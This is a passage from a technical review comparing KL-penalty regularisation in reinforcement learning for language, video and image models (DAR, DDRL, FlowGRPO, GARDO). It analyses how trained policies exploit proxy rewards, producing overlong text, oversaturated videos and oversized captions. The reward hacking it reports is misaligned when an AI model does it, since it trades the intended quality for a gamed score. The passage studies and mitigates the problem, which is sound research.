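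At the published settings, advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.05, so while π_t is still close to π₀, a reply only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. Training is then close to ordinary supervised learning on the better-scoring replies. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplying the rewards and GPT-4-Turbo as an independent judge, DAR's replies beat the initial model's in 92.4% of comparisons across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. These figures compare two training methods and do not isolate the effect of the penalty's direction.

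In DAR, lowering α loosened the tie to the initial model and raised performance, but at α = 0 the replies became needlessly long and 8% had no ending marker. He et al. describe this as reward hacking. DAR fitted the policy with the same forward KL at every α, so the change came from removing the initial model from the target.

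## Data-anchored reinforcement learning for video and image models

The largest test of a forward KL penalty towards data comes from video generation. Ye and colleagues, at Stanford, NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, used about a million GPU-hours to compare Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL) with two earlier methods. NVIDIA then trained its Cosmos-Predict2.5 video models with DDRL.

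### A stable KL and noisy videos

A diffusion model turns noise, x_T, into a finished video, x_0, over many steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current state x_t, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner state x_{t−1} from a Gaussian whose mean is set using that prediction. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action and rewards only x_0.

If such a policy and the reference model use the same variance at a step, the KL between their Gaussian distributions is proportional to the squared difference between their noise predictions. Adding up these KL terms along paths generated by the policy gives the reverse KL over whole paths. FlowGRPO, one of the two baselines, adapts GRPO to diffusion-type models and penalises this quantity. The other baseline, DanceGRPO, has no KL penalty and instead starts all its samples for a prompt from the same random noise.

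Ye and colleagues argue that FlowGRPO compares the policy with the reference model at noisy states where the reference model had little training. A small divergence at each step can also add up to a large change in the finished video. To test this, they trained with β = 0.1, ten times the value they later chose for FlowGRPO. The KL levelled off about halfway through the run, yet videos from later checkpoints had unrealistic noise textures.

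This fits their diagnosis but does not establish it. Many different policies have the same KL from the reference model, so the policy can keep changing while the KL stays level. Even an exact reverse KL penalises a flaw only weakly if the reference model produces it fairly often. A more direct test would compare the reference model's noise predictions on the flawed videos with those of a stronger model.

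Other work disagrees about how much a reverse KL penalty helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that it mainly slows training. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards, much as Gao and colleagues found for language models. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation, although its own method achieved a better balance of reward and diversity without one.

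*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* collects figures that are more favourable to the KL penalty. FlowGRPO trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) to a score of 0.95 both with and without the penalty on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. On ImageReward, a learned preference score not used in training, the penalised model scored 1.03 and the unpenalised one 0.44, so the penalty did more than delay over-optimisation, at least on this task.

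### The diffusion loss as a forward KL over noising paths

DDRL takes a real video, adds a known amount of noise and penalises the policy's error in predicting that noise. This penalty is the ordinary diffusion loss, which the following steps connect to a forward KL.

Let p̃ be the distribution of whole paths x_0, x_1, …, x_T that begin with an example from the data distribution p and add noise step by step. The policy generates its paths in the other direction, from x_T to x_0. The forward KL over paths is the average of log p̃ − log π over noised data. If both x_0 and x_t are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact bell curve for the state between them, q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_0). Writing p̃ in terms of these curves and cancelling repeated terms leaves

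KL(p̃‖π) = C + Σ_{t≥2} E[KL(q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_0)‖π(x_{t−1}|x_t))] − E[log π(x_0|x_1)],

where C does not depend on the policy. Each KL in the sum compares two bell curves with the same variance, so it is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. The means differ only because one uses the true noise ε and the other the policy's prediction ε_π. Each term therefore becomes

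w_t·‖ε_π(x_t, t) − ε‖²,

with a weight w_t that depends only on the noise schedule. The last term takes the same form. The weighted diffusion loss thus equals the forward KL over paths, up to a constant.

A penalty on paths also limits the divergence between finished videos. By the data-processing inequality, KL(p‖π) for the videos is at most KL(p̃‖π) for the paths. A rise in the diffusion loss is informative. Ye and colleagues report that once a checkpoint's diffusion loss has risen by more than 10%, most of its outputs are hacked. The level of the loss is not itself a distance, as with a language model's supervised loss, because a noisy video never fully determines which noise was added to it.

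FlowGRPO and DDRL both penalise squared errors in noise prediction. FlowGRPO measures them at states the policy reached, using the reference model's prediction as the target. DDRL measures them at noised data, where the true noise is known. DDRL therefore doesn't rely on a reference model's predictions at states unlike the noised data, but it also doesn't measure the policy's errors at those states.

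*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a low training loss of this kind gives no information about how often a property of the data, such as well-formed objects, survives in generated images. An early error can lead generation into states that the training data rarely cover, and later errors then compound. A guarantee is possible if the prediction error is small at every state, but a low average error over noised data does not establish this. The bound on finished videos avoids the problem only because it assumes the exact weights w_t and a sampler with random steps.

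### The theorem and its transformed reward

Adding a forward KL penalty to an ordinary reward does not make the exponential tilt optimal, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed. Ye and colleagues call the resulting optimum incorrect and recover the tilt by transforming the reward first. Their objective for each prompt is

E_π[λ((R(x_0) − Z)/β)] − KL(p̃‖π), with λ(u) = −exp(−u)

and Z = β·log E_p[exp(R/β)].

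At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each path must equal the same constant, μ:

−exp(−(R − Z)/β) + p̃/π = μ.

Solving for π gives π = p̃/(μ + exp(−(R − Z)/β)). If μ is zero, this becomes p̃·exp((R − Z)/β), and the definition of Z ensures that these probabilities sum to one, so μ = 0 is the correct value. Adding up all the paths that end in the same video gives

π(x_0) = p(x_0)·exp((R(x_0) − Z)/β),

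which is the exponential tilt of the data.

The transform keeps the order of the rewards but squeezes the high ones together just below zero, so an extreme reward is worth barely more than a good one. At β = 0.1, rewards that exceed Z by 0.1, 0.5 and 1 become −0.37, −0.007 and −0.00005.

The cap at zero also removes the incentive to leave the data's support, a protection that an untransformed forward objective lacks. At the optimum, a little extra probability on any of the data's videos is worth exactly μ, or zero. The same probability on a video outside that support is worth λ(u), which is negative however high the video scores.

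By the theorem, DDRL has the same optimal policy as a reverse KL penalty with a perfect reference model, so its target is no safer. Any advantage has to come from the data being a better anchor than the reference model, or from a penalty that can be estimated more reliably during training.

The transformed objective would also be very hard to train. At β = 0.01, the value in the video experiments, an output that scores 0.1 below Z has a transformed reward of about −22,000, while one that scores 0.1 above it has −0.00005. The gradient would come almost entirely from the worst samples in each batch. Z is also difficult to estimate. The average reward of the policy's own samples is not a safe substitute because, at the target policy, it exceeds Z by β times the reverse KL from the data. Overestimating Z makes μ negative, and the policy can then gain again by moving outside the data's support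 if the score there is high enough.

### What the practical algorithm optimises

The version of DDRL in the experiments leaves out λ. According to the project page from NVIDIA, this keeps the reward scales consistent during training. The practical version also drops the weights w_t for stability. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt and a matching example from the dataset.
2. Generate a group of N videos for the prompt with the policy and score them.
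3. Compute each video's advantage, A = (R − mean)/(β·std), from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. At each selected noise level, add fresh noise to the dataset example and measure the policy's error in predicting it.
5. Subtract A·log π(x_t|x_{t+1}), where x_{t+1} and x_t are successive states of a generated video.
6. Sum over the group and the noise levels, and update the parameters to reduce the total.

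The update makes the policy better at denoising real videos and makes the steps that led to above-average videos more likely. But the theorem does not cover it. Without the transform, the condition for an optimum is (R − Z)/β + p/π = μ, which gives

π(x_0) = β·p(x_0)/(Λ − R(x_0)), with Λ = Z + β·μ.

This is the ordinary optimum under a forward KL penalty, which the transform was supposed to avoid, and it no longer depends on Z. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation σ replaces β with βσ, so the penalty weakens as the scores of a prompt's videos become more alike.

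In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, if the data never contain the overrated answer, H, the optimal policy under the transformed objective never produces H. Under the untransformed objective, the optimal policy produces H 81% of the time.

These figures are only a guide to real training. Without the weights w_t, the diffusion loss is no longer exactly a KL over paths, so one cannot simply put the experiments' β into the formula. The runs also seem to have stopped well short of any such optimum, since DDRL's reward was still rising when training ended and DanceGRPO had found higher-scoring videos. The optimum of the objective therefore does not explain what protected DDRL's videos.

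Two features of the training probably helped. At high noise levels, a noised real video and a partly generated one look almost alike, so the data term constrains the same predictions that the policy uses in its early steps. The baselines' flaws were also the kind that a forward KL is good at preventing. A policy that oversaturates every video no longer produces the natural-looking videos that are common in the data, whereas a defect in one video out of a hundred would hardly affect the loss.

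### The video experiments

Ye and colleagues started from versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models generated 93-frame, high-resolution videos from text, with or without an opening image. One reward was the average of three scores from VideoAlign, a fine-tuned vision-language model that rates text alignment, motion quality and visual quality. The other was the average of five VBench scores for properties such as smooth motion and consistent backgrounds.

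After 256 iterations, both baselines showed severe reward hacking. DanceGRPO's videos were garish and often didn't match the prompt, while FlowGRPO's were blurry and jittery. People preferred the base model's videos to either, and varying FlowGRPO's β from 0.001 to 0.1 did not solve the problem. For the main comparison, the researchers therefore cut training to 128 iterations, tested a running average of the weights and set β to 0.01 for both FlowGRPO and DDRL. They also lowered the learning rate for the larger model. The table shows average VideoAlign rewards on 1,044 test prompts.

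| Model and input | Base | DanceGRPO | FlowGRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| 2B, text and image | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
| 14B, text | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
| 14B, text and image | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |

In every combination of model, reward and input, voters preferred DDRL's videos to those of the base model and both baselines. The text-only result at 14 billion parameters is the most convincing, because DDRL also had the highest reward there. With the smaller model, FlowGRPO's reward had not risen, so comparing DDRL with it is closer to comparing DDRL with an untrained model.

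DanceGRPO raised its average but lowered one of the three scores, text alignment. For the smaller model, text alignment fell from 1.69 to 1.50 (11%) with text input and from 1.57 to 1.46 (7%) with an opening image, although the caption to the paper's chart of the changes gives 16% and 28%. DDRL improved all three scores for both models and both kinds of input. Ye and colleagues describe it as the only method to do so, which is true at 2 billion parameters, but at 14 billion FlowGRPO also improved all three.

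DDRL also tolerated longer training. Doubling the smaller model's run to 256 iterations raised its VideoAlign reward from 0.604 to 0.627 with text input and from 0.177 to 0.180 with an opening image, and further votes showed no loss of quality.

### Merging two training stages, and the cost

DDRL's loss already contains the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may be unnecessary. The researchers compared two routes from the same pretrained model. One began with 20,000 iterations of supervised training on 512 GPUs and then applied DDRL. The other applied DDRL directly, using the same high-quality dataset. Both reached similar rewards, with diffusion losses of 0.121 after the supervised stage and DDRL, and 0.119 after DDRL alone. The direct route also used far fewer distinct videos. Generating videos for reinforcement learning took the most computation in both routes, which limits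 the savings from skipping supervised training.

DDRL needs no reference model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of the 14-billion-parameter model would occupy about 28 gigabytes, spread over several GPUs. This saving disappears when developers train only a small add-on to a frozen network, as in LoRA, because they can recover the reference model by switching the add-on off.

In its standard form, DDRL's penalty takes more computation than FlowGRPO's. With eight videos per prompt and ten noise levels, DDRL evaluates the policy 80 times for the reward term and another 80 times for the diffusion loss. FlowGRPO's penalty instead needs 80 evaluations of the reference model, which take less computation because they require no gradients. However, the GPUs can calculate DDRL's diffusion loss while a separate server computes the rewards.

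A variant computes the diffusion loss only once per generated video, at a random noise level, which reduces the total number of evaluations from 160 to 88. Ye and colleagues call it as effective as the standard version. After 256 iterations, its reward was slightly higher with text input (0.636 against 0.627) but clearly lower with an opening image (0.143 against 0.180).

### Text rendering with synthetic data

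In the video experiments, DDRL could have benefited just from having good videos as its data. An image experiment removed that advantage by using images from the base model itself as the data. The researchers trained SD3.5-M to render text legibly, with a reward from optical character recognition (OCR). Many of the base model's images contained misspelled text, but they showed the ordinary backgrounds that a policy might otherwise lose. Because the data were samples from the reference model, the penalty approximated a forward KL towards that model.

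The researchers trained for around 300 iterations and chose checkpoints with similar OCR scores. ImageReward and PickScore are learned preference scores that none of the methods optimised. The last column is the percentage of votes for a method minus the percentage for DDRL.

| Method | OCR | ImageReward | PickScore | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 1.13 | 0.865 | – |
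| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.837 | −53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | 0.855 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0.865 | 0 |

The baselines tended to simplify the picture and fill its centre with a large caption. DDRL scored about two points lower on OCR accuracy but stayed close to the base model on both preference scores, and voters clearly preferred its images.

For this test, the researchers made the DanceGRPO baseline by removing FlowGRPO's reverse KL penalty and fixing the starting noise for each prompt. The two baselines had almost identical OCR scores, but FlowGRPO did much better on both preference scores and in the votes. The reverse KL penalty evidently helped here, although it did not prevent all the damage.

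### Weighing the evidence for DDRL

The roughly 9,600 human comparisons in the video experiments are unusually extensive for this field, but only fifteen people voted, and half of them had co-written the paper. The voters did not know which method had produced each video, though someone familiar with the methods might still recognise DanceGRPO's colours or FlowGRPO's jitter. The main comparison had 24 pairings (two models, two rewards, two kinds of input and three opponents), so an even split would give each about 400 votes. With 400 votes, sampling error alone gives the vote margin a standard error of up to five percentage points.

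The paper defines its vote measure with an example in which DDRL wins 40% of comparisons and loses 18%, but it gives the margin as 32 instead of 22. The example also treats a positive margin as favouring DDRL, although negative margins favour it in the results. These mistakes are probably in the explanation and not in the counting, but they make the exact margins harder to trust.

Several other settings differed between the methods. In the video runs, FlowGRPO generated its training samples in 10 denoising steps and the other methods in 20. DanceGRPO trained on 12 of those 20 steps and DDRL on 10. In the image test, the researchers lowered DDRL's learning rate to a third of the FlowGRPO recipe's because they found the lower rate more stable. A lower learning rate would tend to keep the model closer to the base model whatever the penalty, so it could account for part of DDRL's better image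 quality.

DDRL was also the only method that trained on real videos during reinforcement learning, and those videos came from the same distribution as the test prompts. No run changed only the direction of the KL. A useful control would keep the reference model but compare its noise predictions with the policy's on noised data. If that worked as well as DDRL, the choice of states would probably explain the improvement.

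The synthetic-data experiment is the closest to a fair comparison of the two penalties, because their anchors are essentially the same. Its results favour a forward KL measured on the anchor's samples over a reverse KL measured on the policy's samples. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of which model supplied the samples, and the learning rates also differed. Rare material in the video data also had little protection, because a style that makes up 1% of the dataset would appear in only about 15% of the 16-example batches.

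### Penalising only the suspicious samples

Results in *GARDO* suggest that a reverse KL penalty can do much better on the same text-rendering task if GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. That division can amplify noise. The table compares runs on SD3.5-M after 600 training steps. HPSv3 is another learned preference score, and the last column measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

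| Method | OCR | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Same, without the division | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Same, with reverse KL (β = 0.01) | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The ordinary reverse KL penalty kept both preference scores slightly above the base model's while raising OCR accuracy to 0.86. That resembles DDRL's result, although the experiments differ in other settings and *GARDO* reports no human votes. A forward KL may therefore be unnecessary for this task.

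GARDO's selective penalty is meant to recover the accuracy lost under the uniform penalty. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the OCR reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models. If an image beats 90% of the batch for legible text but an average of only 30% on the other models, the difference is 0.6, so the image is a likely candidate for the penalty. GARDO also multiplies positive advantages by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which rewards good images more if they are unusual.

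A counting test shows why one might want a looser anchor. *GARDO* trained models to draw one to nine objects and then tested them on ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for GRPO with a reverse KL penalty (β = 0.04), 28% for GRPO without a penalty, and 38% for GARDO. Most of GARDO's gain over the penalised run therefore came from removing the constraint.

GARDO depends on the other reward models detecting flaws that the proxy does not. It also lowers quality on some tasks. When the reward was GenEval, GARDO reached 0.95 but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27, below the base model's 9.70. The uniform penalty reached only 0.81 on GenEval but raised HPSv3 to 10.17. Running extra reward models also takes a lot of compute for video, where nobody has yet shown that the method scales.

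### A better reference model

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* keeps a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model but strengthens that model by applying classifier-free guidance to the pretrained network. Training uses the exponential tilt formula, in which an output's reward equals β times its log-ratio to the reference, plus an unknown constant for the prompt. Subtracting a group average from both sides removes the constant, and training then matches the centred log-ratios to the centred rewards. The method scales each image's KL penalty by its reward, so the penalty is weighted most heavily for the images most likely to be exploiting the reward.

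On text rendering, the new method matched FlowGRPO with a KL penalty at an OCR score of 0.92, but scored slightly lower on PickScore (22.40 against 22.44) and ImageReward (0.87 against 0.95). On GenEval it reached 0.93 against FlowGRPO's 0.95, with a slightly higher PickScore and a slightly lower ImageReward. Its main benefit over FlowGRPO is faster training. The penalty prevents the kind of over-optimisation seen in DiffusionNFT, a fast method without the fixed anchor, which scored 0.97 on OCR but −0.81 on ImageReward. In a variant of the new method whose moving reference followed the policy too quickly, the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

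### Measuring the finished images

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that a squared difference in noise prediction constrains how the policy generates an image and only indirectly which images it generates. They keep that penalty and add a reward that compares sets of finished images. In the simplest version, an image x receives

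E_{x′∼π}[d(x, x′)] − E_{y∼ref}[d(x, y)],

where d is a power of the distance between two images in the model's compressed representation. The first average rewards an image for differing from the policy's other images for the prompt, which discourages collapse. The second penalises it for being unlike images from the pretrained model.

This combination addresses a weakness in each KL penalty. Unlike the forward KL, the second average grows as an image moves away from the reference images. It also needs only samples from the reference model (eight per prompt in the experiments), whereas the reverse KL needs more than samples. However, the added reward depends on how well the distance measures what matters in an image, and a small but dangerous detail might barely change that distance.

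Passaro and colleagues compared methods at equal proxy reward, using three random seeds and sweeping the KL weight of their baseline. Only one KL weight let the baseline reach the target GenEval score of 0.96 in every run. At that weight, the Fréchet distance between its images and the pretrained model's, which measures how much their visual features differ, was 120. Three versions of the added reward reduced this distance to 111–114 and raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.193–0.225. Each training step took only 3–9% longer.

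The improvement in diversity and drift is good evidence that there are ways other than raising β to keep a policy close to its anchor. It is weaker evidence about image quality, because the main measures give higher scores to images that resemble the pretrained model's output, including its faults, and no people judged the images. The main comparisons do not include DDRL.

### Has anyone reproduced DDRL?

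No independent replication of DDRL's results appears to have been published by October 2026. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* cites the million GPU-hours and about 10,000 human evaluations as validation at industrial scale, but these figures come from the original experiments. The documentation for NVIDIA's Cosmos-RL library lists FlowGRPO and DDRL under a "deprecated" heading. That label may refer to the old training code and not to the methods, so it is little evidence that NVIDIA found a problem with DDRL.
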